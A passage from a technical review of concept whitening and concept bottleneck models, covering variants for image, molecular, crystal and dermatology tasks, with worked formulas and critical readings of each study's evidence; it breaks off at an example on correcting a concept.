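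The formula is easiest to read when the layer encodes the labels perfectly, because M² is then simply the correlation matrix of the labels. For two labels with correlation ρ, the uncorrelated axes reach

M_pp = ½(√(1 + ρ) + √(1 − ρ)).

The table gives the results for ρ = 0.8. "Exclusive" axes must have zero correlation with the other label. The halfway compromise uses Łazęcka and Szczurek's parameter λ, which ranges from uncorrelated axes (λ = 0) to unconstrained ones (λ = 1).

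| Choice of axes | Correlation with own label | Correlation with other label | Correlation between the axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Halfway (λ = ½) | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Uncorrelated | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Exclusive | 0.60 | 0 | −0.80 |

Decorrelation is a fairly mild constraint for two concepts. In the airplane example, where the concepts have a correlation of 0.41, uncorrelated axes can still each have a correlation of 0.98 with their own concept. The loss grows with the number of related concepts. For ten labels that all have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, the correlation between each axis and its own label falls to 0.69.

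Exclusive axes involve a much larger trade-off, and sometimes they do not exist. If every picture belongs to exactly one of five categories, the five labels always add up to 1, so an axis uncorrelated with four of them is also uncorrelated with the fifth. Łazęcka and Szczurek encountered this case in a simulation with five labels whose mutual correlations were all −0.25, and could report no exclusive solution.

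The best arrangement of axes depends partly on the measure. In the simulations, two disentanglement scores based on regressions that use all the axes together improved as the axes became more correlated. A third score, which measures how far the best single axis for a label outperforms the second best, was better when the axes were uncorrelated. Someone who reads one axis at a time may therefore prefer a different layer from someone who uses them all together.

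### Perpendicular directions with correlated activations

Perpendicular directions always have uncorrelated activations in a whitened layer, but not necessarily in an ordinary one. The covariance of the activations along directions a and b is aᵀΣb, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the layer's activations, and it can be large even when aᵀb is zero. An ordinary layer can therefore have perpendicular directions for "airplane" and "sky" whose activations rise together.

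Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, took this approach with concept vectors for finished networks. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. "Beard" and "necktie" often occur together there, since both are common in pictures of men, and vectors fitted to one attribute at a time point in similar directions. The researchers put the vectors into the rows of a matrix C and added the penalty

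‖W ⊙ (CCᵀ − I)‖²

to the loss that fits each vector to its own concept. CCᵀ contains the cosines between the vectors, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so the weights in W determine how strongly the penalty affects each pair.

Within 300 epochs, the vectors were close to perpendicular in both networks tested, VGG16 and ResNet18, and the AUC for each vector's own concept had barely changed. The same happened on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds in which the researchers had paired each beak type with a particular tail 70% of the time. This is consistent with Łazęcka and Szczurek's theorem, which concerns uncorrelated activations and measures alignment by correlation. A layer with many more channels than concepts also has enough dimensions for the vectors to be perpendicular.

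The adjusted vectors improved image editing. Moving an image's internal representation along the original "necktie" vector could also add a moustache, whereas the adjusted vector added the necktie with less of what usually accompanies it. Erogullari and colleagues mainly use the weights to separate the most entangled pairs of concepts, but low weights within a topic would give something close to the block pattern that Chen and colleagues proposed. The adjusted vectors are still directions in an already trained network, so its individual channels are no easier to interpret than before.

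### A tree of concepts

Some concepts overlap because one is a kind of the other. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, arranged their concepts in a tree, with Melrose, Fuji and Golden as children of "apple", and changed the alignment objective to follow it. Write mᵢ for the average whitened vector of concept i, and suppose concept i has Nᵢ children. The new objective is

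Σᵢ [qᵢᵀmᵢ + (1/Nᵢ) Σ_c q_cᵀmᵢ],

where c runs over the children of i. The first term is the original objective. The second is larger when pictures of the parent also activate the children's axes. Collecting the terms for one child shows the effect, which is to pull the Melrose axis towards the Melrose average plus a third of the average for apples in general.

All the axes must still be perpendicular, so parent and child concepts have to share the length of the same vector. Suppose the average apple has a whitened length of 3. On its own, the original objective would put the whole length on the "apple" axis. If only the apple pictures counted, the new objective would give the "apple" axis a score of 2.6 and each of the three varieties 0.87. A generic apple then activates all three variety axes, although it can be at most one variety. The new objective has no separate term for the reverse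 relation, that every Melrose is an apple.

The published pseudocode also differs from the formula in that it computes the extra term for a child's axis from the child's own pictures instead of the parent's. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, this term would change how much weight each child gets without connecting the child to its parent.

A second addition, the semantic constraint loss, handles concepts at the same level. It pushes pictures of sibling classes at least a set distance apart and requires a picture to be closer to its siblings than to its cousins by a set margin. If that margin is 1, a picture at distance 2 from a sibling and 2.5 from a cousin incurs a penalty of 0.5. Unlike the alignment objective, this loss acts on the representations, so it can change the features as well as the rotation.

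Dai and colleagues used 9,173 photographs of agricultural objects in 21 classes, a dataset they call Agri-ImageNet. They set aside 64 training pictures per class for alignment and ran one rotation step after every 30 task batches. Plain concept whitening, the tree version, and the tree version with the semantic loss all averaged between 69% and 70% accuracy over five runs with a ResNet50. The reported spread was above three percentage points, so the differences mean little. The comparison also lacks a network without whitening, so it cannot show how whitening itself affects accuracy.

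The evidence for better concepts is a two-dimensional map of the latent space. The three apple varieties were scattered among the other fruit under plain whitening but formed a group under the new method. Rotation preserves distances, so it cannot have brought them together. The features themselves must have changed, most likely because of the semantic loss, which trains the network for almost exactly this outcome.

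The top-ranked pictures are more informative about the axes. At layer 4, the five pictures that most activated plain whitening's "Melrose" axis all showed weeds, while the new method already retrieved suitable pictures for the concepts shown. Dai and colleagues chose six concepts at random for this comparison and reported no AUC, so it's hard to say how general the improvement is.

### Labelled and free axes in one subspace

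The tree method needs a separate set of example pictures for every axis, but in practice some labels are less specific than others. A collection might have some pictures labelled "hooked beak" and many more labelled only "beak". Barton and colleagues designed Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening (MGCW) to use both kinds of label.

MGCW assigns a group of axes to each high-level concept. Some axes in the group represent labelled sub-concepts, and one or more are free. The "beak" group, for example, might contain axes for "long beak" and "short beak" and a free axis for any other kind of beak. The group's concept gives each free axis a partial label from the start, unlike the hundreds of free axes in the original method.

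The objective has two parts. Let u be the whitened, pooled vector of a picture. For each labelled sub-concept, the first part takes the average of qₖᵀu over its pictures, as in ordinary concept whitening. For each high-level concept with a group of axes S, the second part takes the average over its pictures of

max qⱼᵀu, with j in S.

Training maximizes the first part plus λ times the second, where λ is now just a weight, and Q must stay orthogonal.

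Taking the maximum means that each partly labelled picture directly affects only one axis. Suppose a cropped picture of a bird's nape scores 0.2 on the axis for black napes, 0.1 on green, 0.4 on red, 0.3 on white and 0.9 on the free axis. The next rotation step turns the free axis towards this picture. Similar pictures will probably score highest on the free axis too and reinforce the change. The procedure resembles k-means clustering, which assigns each point to its nearest centre and then moves the centres.

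Like k-means, it has the weakness that its result can depend on the starting point. If blue napes score highest on the "black" axis at first, the second part of the objective pulls that axis towards them, and only the labelled pictures of black napes pull it back. The objective doesn't guarantee that any pictures will score highest on the free axis.

MGCW and the block-diagonal layer that Chen and colleagues proposed both divide the axes into groups, but MGCW whitens fully, so even axes in the same group must be uncorrelated. If every bird had one of five equally common nape colours, the colour labels would have correlations of −0.25 with one another, and uncorrelated axes could reach an average correlation of at most 0.89 with their labels. The grouping encourages sub-concepts to lie on the axes of their own group but doesn't confine them there, because the objective doesn't penalize information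 about napes on the "belly" or "tail" axes.

### Where the blue napes went

Barton and colleagues tested the free axes on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs with labelled body parts. They gave the "nape colour" group labelled axes for black, green, red and white, plus one free axis. The high-level set contained pictures of napes in all four colours and of blue napes, which had no sub-concept label. They hoped the blue napes would gather on the free axis.

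With MGCW at the seventh of eight positions in a ResNet18, the eight pictures that most activated the free axis shared a colouring that none of the labelled axes covered. Barton and colleagues describe them in a poster as blue-naped birds. When MGCW was in an early layer, the top pictures had less in common. The labelled axes weren't perfect either, since several of the top pictures for the "green" axis had green leaves in the background and no green nape.

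Eight pictures are a small sample, and they do not show where the remaining blue napes went. A stronger test would have been to compute the free axis's AUC for blue napes, using the labels the researchers had withheld from training. Exploratory runs with several free axes per group trained stably, with accuracies of 73.8% to 75.7% at the eight positions, but they leave the same question open.

### Purity on birds and scenes

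Barton and colleagues measured purity for the labelled sub-concepts with the same kind of one-versus-rest AUC as in the original tests. They used a small and a large set of concepts for each of two tasks. The large bird set had 36 sub-concepts in nine groups, such as beak, belly and tail. The large scene set had 38 kinds of object in four groups, such as animals and food. For comparison, they used a concept bottleneck model with the same backbone, taking its raw concept predictions in place of axis activations.

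| Concept set | MGCW | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, small | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Birds, large | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Scenes, small | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Scenes, large | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Surprisingly, a layer that only rotates its features outperforms a model trained directly to predict the concepts. This result may depend on how well the researchers tuned the bottleneck model, so the comparison with plain concept whitening is more useful. On the large bird set at position 7, MGCW scored 0.822, against the 0.670 reported earlier for plain whitening. On scenes, the gap between the two methods was largest at the first position and mostly disappeared in deep layers.

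Barton and colleagues attribute this contrast to the concepts. Napes, backs and throats are next to one another and come in the same colours, while animals, food and sports equipment are different enough for plain whitening to separate. This seems plausible, but some of MGCW's advantage may come from having the high-level picture sets as well as the labelled sub-concepts, since the plain version received only the sub-concepts.

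A further test measures how well the axes work when someone already knows the high-level concept. The masked AUC compares a sub-concept only with others in its group, for example red napes with black, green and white ones. The baseline AUC compares it with all other concepts in the space.

| Network and concept set | Position | Masked AUC | Baseline AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, birds, small | 7 | 0.834 | 0.691 |
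| ResNet18, birds, large | 7 | 0.865 | 0.616 |
| ResNet50, birds, large | 11 | 0.871 | 0.645 |
| ResNet18, scenes, small | 8 | 0.861 | 0.759 |
| ResNet18, scenes, large | 8 | 0.887 | 0.758 |
| ResNet50, scenes, large | 16 | 0.901 | 0.787 |

The baseline scores are much lower than the purity scores for what looks like the same comparison. On the large bird set with ResNet18 at position 7, the purity is 0.822 and the baseline is 0.616. Barton and colleagues describe the two in similar terms and don't explain the difference, so it's safest to treat them as separate measures and not compare them.

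They take the rise from baseline to masked scores, about 40% on the large bird set and 17% on the large scene set, as evidence that the partition works. But the rise could also mean that the axes separate concepts poorly across groups. In the large bird set, other members of the same group make up only about a tenth of the negatives. If both scores use the same activations and the concepts have similar numbers of pictures, an AUC of 0.865 within groups and 0.616 overall implies about 0.59 against concepts from other groups. The axis for red napes would then separate red from black napes well but barely separate red napes from red throats, even though the groups were meant to keep such concepts apart.

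Barton and colleagues consider masked scores ill-defined for plain concept whitening because it has no groups. But one could still use its "red nape" axis to rank only pictures of napes. Without that control, the rise in scores may come largely from the easier comparison.

### Accuracy, crops and fixed groups

The accuracy losses reported earlier, mostly below 2% and always below 5%, depend on where MGCW is placed. Positions 3 and 4 preserved accuracy best, while position 5 on birds and position 8 on scenes did worse. The ResNet18 scene axes were purest at position 8, so a user may have to choose between purity and accuracy. At the best position for each architecture, accuracy rose slightly for ResNet50 and DenseNet161 on birds and fell by less than 2% for the other combinations of architecture and dataset.

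Cropping matters more here than in the original tests. A photograph of a bird usually shows its nape, throat and tail together, but Barton and colleagues cropped out each part so that every concept picture shows mainly one. This removes much of the overlap that makes related concepts difficult. A high purity score on crops does not show that the "red nape" axis stays inactive for a whole bird with a red throat and a black nape. The score is also a single pooled number per axis, which can hide leakage.

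MGCW's design has two other limits. As in the original method, the concept pictures change only the rotation, not the features, so Barton and colleagues suggest training the backbone on the concepts too. Someone also has to define the groups in advance and assign each sub-concept to exactly one. This works for body parts, but a concept such as "blue" applies to napes, wings and tails, and MGCW can represent it only as several unrelated axes.

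### Finding sub-concepts in a concept's own vector

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, look for unlabelled sub-concepts without whitening. They start from a concept embedding model, which is related to the bottleneck model but represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. A model trained only on the label "contains vegetables" may still encode onions and carrots in different parts of that vector. This is leakage by the definition used earlier, since the vector holds more information than its label. The extra information makes it possible to discover the sub-concepts.

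The Concept Splitting procedure collects the "vegetables" vectors of all training pictures in which the model detects vegetables. It then uses them to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs each vector from a few active features out of a large set. Each feature becomes a candidate sub-concept, and the pictures that activate it become its positive examples. A person can name the candidate by looking at the pictures that activate it most. Applying the same steps to pictures without vegetables finds sub-concepts that occur only when the parent concept is absent.

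Hill and colleagues then train a new model with the discovered labels, and in this model the hierarchy enters the arithmetic. The probability of a parent concept is

p = ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻),

where p⁺ is approximately the probability of its likeliest sub-concept and p⁻ that of the likeliest sub-concept that rules it out. If the model gives onions 0.9 and carrots 0.2, and the likeliest excluding sub-concept has 0.3, the probability of vegetables is ½(0.9 + 0.7) = 0.8. Detecting onions therefore raises the probability of vegetables directly, a relation that the perpendicular axes of the whitening methods don't provide.

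Hill and colleagues tested the discovered concepts more thoroughly than Barton and colleagues tested their free axes. They ran a user study and built PseudoKitchens, a set of computer-generated kitchen pictures whose contents are known exactly. Correcting discovered sub-concepts by hand at test time improved the model's answers, which suggests that the model used those sub-concepts. A follow-up paper, *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), extends the method from two levels to deeper hierarchies.

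## Whitened concepts for molecules, crystals and medical images

Researchers have tried concept whitening with concepts that experts already used. Chemists, for example, can calculate a molecule's weight or polarity from its structure, and dermatologists examine moles with a checklist. Many of these concepts are numbers instead of categories, and a molecule or mole usually has several at once.

### Whitening the atoms of a molecule

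*Explainable AI in drug discovery* (Proietti, Ragno and colleagues, 2023) applied concept whitening to graph neural networks that predict the properties of candidate drugs. These networks represent a molecule as a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are bonds, and give each atom a vector. Each layer updates an atom's vector using the vectors of the atoms bonded to it, so after three layers the vector reflects the atoms up to three bonds away. A readout step then sums the atoms' vectors, or takes the maximum of each coordinate, and a classifier predicts the property from the result.

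The networks had three graph layers, each with 128 coordinates and followed by a normalization layer. Proietti and colleagues trained them normally, then replaced all three normalization layers with concept whitening and trained further. The mathematics is almost the same as for images, except that the layer computes its mean and covariance over atoms instead of image positions. One extra epoch had been enough for scene photographs but gave very poor results here, so the researchers allowed up to fifty.

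Each axis produces one number per atom, and the layer must again reduce these numbers to a single concept activation. Molecules have no grid, so the max-pooling that Chen and colleagues preferred cannot be used. Proietti and colleagues tried the mean, the maximum, the mean of the positive values, and two new rules that average the values of only the atoms scoring highest along a learned direction.

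Several of the concepts are counts, but none of these rules counts atoms. If six oxygen atoms have the same value on an axis, their maximum is the same as for one, and a mean gives a proportion. An atom's vector includes its surroundings, so the network can count roughly within three bonds. Beyond that, the axis depends on features that correlate with the count.

### From a number to a set of examples

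Proietti and colleagues got a set of examples from a numerical descriptor by choosing a cut-off and taking all the molecules on one side of it. Several cut-offs come from Lipinski's rule of five, a rule of thumb for drugs taken by mouth, and most of the rest are averages over the data set. In the table, logP measures how much more readily a molecule dissolves in oil than in water, heteroatoms are atoms other than carbon and hydrogen, and drug-likeness is a score from 0 to 1 that combines eight other properties.

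| Data set | Property to predict | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| BBBP | Crosses from the blood into the brain | Drug-likeness > 0.62, polar surface area > 70.7, logP < 5, nitrogen and oxygen atoms < 5, heteroatoms < 6 |
| BACE | Inhibits an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease | Drug-likeness > 0.52, polar surface area > 95.2, weight < 500, hydrogen-bond acceptors < 10, donors < 5 |
| ClinTox | Failed clinical trials because of toxicity | Drug-likeness > 0.53, weight < 500, acceptors < 10, logP < 5, heteroatoms < 7 |
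| HIV | Inhibits replication of HIV | Acceptors < 10, donors < 5, logP < 2.98, double bonds < 2.41, oxygen atoms < 5 |

A cut-off discards most of the information in a numerical property. Molecules weighing 150 and 499 daltons are equally good examples of "weight < 500", while one weighing 501 isn't an example. The cut-off also sets whether high or low values count as examples, which the concept's short name doesn't show. For example, the axis that Proietti and colleagues call "# Heteroatoms" should be high for molecules with few heteroatoms.

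Cut-offs that most molecules pass cause a further problem, because whitening puts the mean of all the data at zero. Suppose a fraction p of the molecules belongs to a concept, and let m_in and m_out be the average whitened vectors of the molecules inside and outside it. With mean pooling and molecules of similar size,

p m_in + (1 − p) m_out = 0,

so m_in = −((1 − p)/p) m_out. If 90% of the molecules weigh less than 500 daltons, m_in is only a ninth as long as m_out. The objective uses m_in alone, so the noise in a small batch can easily swamp it. Choosing the heavy molecules as the concept would give the same direction, reversed, with a signal nine times as strong. Lipinski's limits describe typical oral drugs, so many of these concept sets probably do contain most of the data.

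Molecular bottleneck models such as *GlassMol* (2026) can avoid cut-offs by learning to predict the numbers themselves.

### Better predictions with any concept

Adding the layers often improved the predictions. The table gives the average AUC over 15 runs for the kind of network that did best on each data set, shown as a range across the five pooling rules.

| Data set | Ordinary network | With concept whitening |
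|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 0.89 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| BACE | 0.86 | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| ClinTox | 0.86 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| HIV | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.80 |

Proietti and colleagues emphasize the results from the best pooling rule in each case, which makes the method look better, but on BACE and ClinTox the whitened network beat the ordinary one with every rule. They think the concepts improve the results by making the atoms' vectors represent relevant information.

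Their own preliminary tests suggest otherwise. To choose concepts for ClinTox, they tried eight descriptors one at a time, and the AUC rose from 0.86 to between 0.91 and 0.95 with each one. On Tox21, a collection of twelve toxicity tests, they tried fourteen descriptors the same way, and the AUC rose from 0.90 to between 0.96 and 0.98 with each. If molecular weight and the number of chlorine atoms help about equally, the cause is more likely to be whitening itself or the additional round of training. The study did not test a whitened network with a random rotation, which would have separated these explanations from the effect of the concepts.

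Whitening did not always improve results, either. On Tox21, one kind of network's score fell from 0.94 to 0.85 when five concepts were used together, even with the best pooling rule. On the HIV data, a simple network without graph layers scored 0.84, higher than all the whitened networks.

### What the molecular axes represent

Proietti and colleagues tested whether whitening separated the concepts by computing the same similarity ratio as Chen and colleagues. A thesis by one of the co-authors, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (La Rosa, 2024), gives figures for BBBP. The ratio between the nitrogen and oxygen count and the polar surface area fell from 0.37 to 0.2, while polar surface area and logP stayed similar, with a ratio of 0.68. La Rosa takes this as a sign of better disentanglement, since unrelated properties are further apart and related ones remain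 close.

But the nitrogen and oxygen count is closely related to polar surface area, because those atoms make up most of a typical drug's polar surface. The two concepts look different because their cut-offs run in opposite directions, with one set containing molecules with few nitrogen and oxygen atoms and the other containing molecules with a large polar surface. The ratio here reflects how the researchers built the sets more than it reflects chemistry.

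Proietti and colleagues also used gradients to measure how strongly the prediction for BBBP depended on each axis. In the last layer, drug-likeness mattered most, followed by the two atom counts, while polar surface area and logP seemed almost irrelevant. This agrees with earlier work by Sakiyama and colleagues, whose best-performing descriptor sets all included drug-likeness and both atom counts. The concepts were taken from that same work, so the agreement is a check on the network rather than a new finding, though the ranking could have come out differently.

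The low score for polar surface area is harder to interpret. Proietti and colleagues describe this property as significantly useful for predicting whether a molecule reaches the brain. Drug-likeness is calculated partly from polar surface area and logP, so the network could get the same information from the drug-likeness axis. Nobody tested these networks for leakage. A useful test would have to subtract how well the true descriptors predict one another, as the oracle impurity score does.

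A chemist who wants to modify a molecule would get more practical use from a picture of which atoms affect an axis. Proietti and colleagues produced these pictures with GNNExplainer, a separate method that searches for the part of a graph that most influences a chosen output. For the heteroatom axis, it picked out mainly oxygen and nitrogen. That is reassuring, but a chemist already knows which atoms are heteroatoms. The pictures also don't show whether these atoms raise or lower the activation, which is supposed to fall as their number grows. A property such as drug-likeness, which doesn't belong to particular atoms, would have been a more informative example.

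The evidence that concept whitening improves explanations is weak. Proietti and colleagues removed the parts of each molecule that GNNExplainer had marked as important for the prediction and measured how far the predicted probability fell, with a larger fall indicating a better explanation. With concept whitening, the average fall increased from 0.24 to 0.31 on BBBP and stayed at 0.45 on BACE, but the standard deviations were around 0.4. On ClinTox, removing these parts slightly raised the predicted probability, with or without concept whitening.

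### Stacking and magnetism in crystals

Delafossites are layered crystals with the formula ABC₂, where A and B are metals and C is oxygen, sulphur, selenium or tellurium. Their properties depend on their elements and how their layers stack. In *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds*, Jovin Joseph and colleagues generated candidate crystals by substituting 57 metals into three known stacking types. They then used a quantum-mechanical simulation to settle the atoms into place, which left 33,520 structures.

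Their network classified crystals by stacking type, and the concepts were three angles between neighbouring A, B and C atoms. They put the whitening layer after the penultimate hidden layer, where it acts on a representation of the whole crystal. They also replaced the sets of concept examples with a second output that predicts the angles as numbers, and added its error to the classification loss with a weight λ. This lets the concept labels shape the features directly, which they never do in the original method.

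With the whitening layer, the network reached a validation accuracy of 84.94%, compared with 85.58% for the same network with batch normalization. This difference could be due to chance. Joseph and colleagues emphasize stability more. As they varied λ, the whitened network's accuracy stayed between about 81% and 85%, while the batch-normalized network's fell to 68% at a very small λ. Adding heavy noise to the angles reduced accuracy to 72% with whitening and 68% with batch normalization. Wrong class labels harmed both networks about equally.

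Some of these comparisons look unreliable. A very small λ should turn the batch-normalized network into an almost ordinary classifier, so its fall to 68% is surprising, and the study doesn't explain it. The same network scored 82% when trained on 1% of the data and 79% when trained on half of it. Accuracy shouldn't fall when the training set grows fiftyfold, and the 1% subset left only about 50 structures for testing.

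A second task was to classify magnetic order. In a ferromagnet the atoms' magnetic moments line up, in an antiferromagnet neighbouring moments oppose one another, and many compounds have no magnetic order. Joseph and colleagues calculated the magnetic interactions in 9,498 structures and used nine concepts. Two were the numbers of outer d-shell electrons in the A and B atoms, and the other seven described J, the strength of the coupling between neighbouring magnetic atoms.

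The whitened network reached 82.6% accuracy on the test set, but always answering "nonmagnetic" would have been right about three quarters of the time or more, because between 73% and 91% of the structures were nonmagnetic, depending on the stacking type. The whitened network was not compared with batch normalization on this task.

Joseph and colleagues measured alignment by R², the share of a concept's variation that a latent coordinate accounts for. It was about 0.6 for the d-electron counts and between 0.4 and 0.5 for the best of the couplings. They describe R² as the match with any latent dimension, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the information is on the concept's own axis. They didn't test for leakage, which R² would not detect.

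The concepts also contain much of what the network was supposed to learn. Each atom's d-electron count is one of the network's inputs. A positive J favours ferromagnetic order and a negative J favours antiferromagnetic order, so knowing the coupling nearly gives the answer. An axis that estimated J accurately for new crystals could still save a computationally intensive calculation, but an R² below 0.5 is far too low for that.

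Joseph and colleagues report some chemical patterns. In one stacking type, for example, iron and cobalt on the A site often occurred with ferromagnetic predictions, and chromium on either site with antiferromagnetic ones. They found these patterns by counting predictions by element, which is possible with any classifier. The axes contributed maps of which atoms in a crystal were linked to each coupling. These maps became stable during training, but the maps for the d-electron counts did not capture the concept properly, even though R² was higher for the d-electron counts than for the couplings.

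The network classified 142,590 crystals whose atoms had not been allowed to settle. It labelled almost all those with the crednerite stacking as nonmagnetic. Joseph and colleagues draw their most ambitious claim from this result, inferring that distortions of the settled structure are essential for magnetism in that stacking. It is at least as likely that the network failed on unfamiliar inputs. It had learned from settled structures, while the new ones were copies of three templates with different elements inserted, including uranium and others absent from the training data.

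### Skin images with several concepts

Chen and colleagues could crop a bed out of a photograph, but concepts in skin images are harder to separate. A mole may have both irregular streaks and a bluish veil, and the available data sets record only that both are present, without boxes showing where. In *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Hou, Xu and Chen (2024) instead used masks to select which regions count towards each concept.

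The method first trains a separate network to predict the concepts from whole-image labels. This network's last layer has a weight vector for each concept, and the inner product of that vector with the features at each position gives a map of where the evidence for the concept is. The map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the positions above a cut-off, usually 0.5, form a mask. If four positions have the values 6, 2, 5 and 1, they become 1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0, and the mask keeps only the first and third. The rotation step is then the same as in ordinary concept whitening, except that everything outside the mask is set to zero.

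Hou and colleagues tested the method on two data sets. Derm7pt supplied 827 magnified pictures of moles and melanomas with 12 concepts, and SkinCon supplied 3,230 pictures of skin diseases, for which they used 22 concepts. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs. MICA was the strongest of the other concept-based models.

| Method | Derm7pt AUC | Derm7pt accuracy | SkinCon AUC | SkinCon accuracy |
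|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 89.5 | 84.5 | 80.9 | 78.9 |
| MICA | 85.6 | 83.9 | 75.9 | 75.6 |
| Concept whitening | 86.5 | 83.9 | 79.5 | 78.3 |
| Concept-Attention Whitening | 88.6 | 84.8 | 80.5 | 79.0 |

Both whitening methods stay close to the ordinary network in accuracy. The advantage of the masks is less certain, because the Derm7pt test set has only about 124 pictures and the two whitening methods differ by roughly one correct picture. A conference reviewer raised this problem and asked Hou and colleagues for repeated splits of the data, which they left for future work.

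The AUC for recognizing the concepts themselves averaged 77.4% on Derm7pt and 78.1% on SkinCon, better than ordinary concept whitening, TCAV or single filters. On Derm7pt, it was 74.8% without a mask and 75.9% with a random mask, so a random mask gave 1.1 of the full 2.6-point gain. Hou and colleagues suggest that random masks help by varying the training data. The remaining 1.5 points are a better estimate than the full gain of how much finding the right region adds.

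These axes still detect concepts poorly by current standards. In *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026), a model built to predict concepts reached an AUC of 91.0% on Derm7pt, and MICA reached 90.4%. The 13-point gap between the axes and these models is large, though the set-ups may differ.

Part of the difficulty may be that some of the concepts are opposites. The supplement to *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* lists 12 concepts for Derm7pt, including five pairs of opposites such as typical and atypical pigment networks, or regular and irregular streaks. If every lesion had exactly one member of a pair, the two labels would have a correlation of −1, and two uncorrelated axes could not both exceed a correlation of 0.71 with their own labels. The real loss is smaller because a lesion may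 have no streaks. Still, a single axis from regular to irregular would suit such a pair better than two perpendicular ones. When a reviewer objected that clinical concepts are related, Hou and colleagues replied that they wanted an exact one-to-one match between coordinates and concepts, and that they planned to try a nearly orthogonal matrix.

They did not test for leakage. They write that whitening makes the coordinates "mutually independent", although it only makes them uncorrelated. Their layer is at position 8 of a ResNet18 or 16 of a ResNet50, and the many convolutions after it could use spatial patterns that are lost in a pooled score. The masks don't prevent this, since they affect only the choice of axes.

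Hou and colleagues report that the most important concepts for melanoma and for ordinary moles matched what dermatologists have found. All 12 concepts come from a checklist dermatologists designed to recognize melanoma, so the match mainly confirms that the network uses them sensibly. The free axes might have revealed something new, as axis 76 perhaps did in the 2020 study of skin lesions, but they didn't examine those axes.

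Researchers can also study the value of clinical concepts without building any axes. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) assembled experts' descriptions of skin diseases into a data set five times the size of SkinCon and measured how well the concepts alone support a diagnosis. Classification worked well only with several kinds of concept, such as shapes and colours together, and the set contained some redundancy. Dermatologists can use this kind of test to learn which concepts are worth recording. The usefulness of an aligned axis also depends on how well the network detects the concept in a picture.

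## Concept bottleneck layers, with and without whitening

A concept whitening layer can detect a concept only as well as the features learned for the main task allow, whereas a concept bottleneck model trains its features on the concepts directly. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea for modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), published the same year as Chen and colleagues' paper on concept whitening.

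In a concept bottleneck model, an encoder g turns the input x into k predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x), and a predictor f computes the answer from them, ŷ = f(ĉ). To convert an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one hidden layer to k neurons and add a loss that trains neuron j to predict concept j. Every training picture therefore needs concept labels as well as an answer.

### Three ways to train the two parts

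Let L_Y be the loss for wrong answers and L_C the total loss for wrong concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes:

- Independent training fits g by minimizing L_C(g(x), c) and fits f on the true concepts by minimizing L_Y(f(c), y).
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f on its predictions by minimizing L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training fits both together by minimizing L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c).

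Independent training fits f to the true concept labels, so f first receives imperfect concept predictions at test time. Sequential training lets f adapt to the encoder's errors. Joint training also lets the task loss change the learned concepts, especially when λ is small. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with k neurons in its middle layer.

The tests used two data sets. One has 36,369 knee X-rays with ten graded concepts, such as joint-space narrowing and bone spurs, used to predict arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3. The other is CUB, the bird photograph collection, with 112 yes-or-no attributes and 200 species. The table gives root mean square errors for knees and percentages of wrong answers for birds. The standard network has no concept outputs, so its concept errors come from linear classifiers fitted to its activations after training.

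| Training | Knee severity | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Standard with added concept loss | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |

The bottleneck doesn't reduce accuracy on the knee task. On the bird task, it lowers accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than six with the other two training schemes. The network with an added concept loss is the most accurate on the bird task, but its prediction doesn't depend on its concept outputs. This network resembles the one with a concept-classification loss that Chen and colleagues used in their similarity test.

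Concept labels can also reduce the number of training examples a model needs. With about a quarter of the X-rays, the sequential model matched the standard network trained on all of them. Koh and colleagues analysed a simple linear case to see why this might happen. With d inputs, k concepts, and noise variances σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the answer, they compared how far each model's error exceeds the best possible error. As the training set grows, the ratio of the independent bottleneck's excess to the standard model's is at most

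[(k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

For 100 inputs, 10 concepts, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, this is 0.18. A short list of cleanly labelled concepts helps most when the answers are noisy.

The bottleneck can also help when irrelevant details change. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds so that each species had its own kind of scene during training, then shuffled the scenes for the test. The standard network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, compared with 48% to 50% for the three bottleneck models. An attribute such as black wings occurs in many species and therefore against many backgrounds, so the background is a poor clue to it.

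### Correcting a concept

Suppose a model grades a knee from joint-space narrowing n and bone spurs s, each scored from 0 to 3, using

ŷ = 0.3 + 0.5n + 0.4s.

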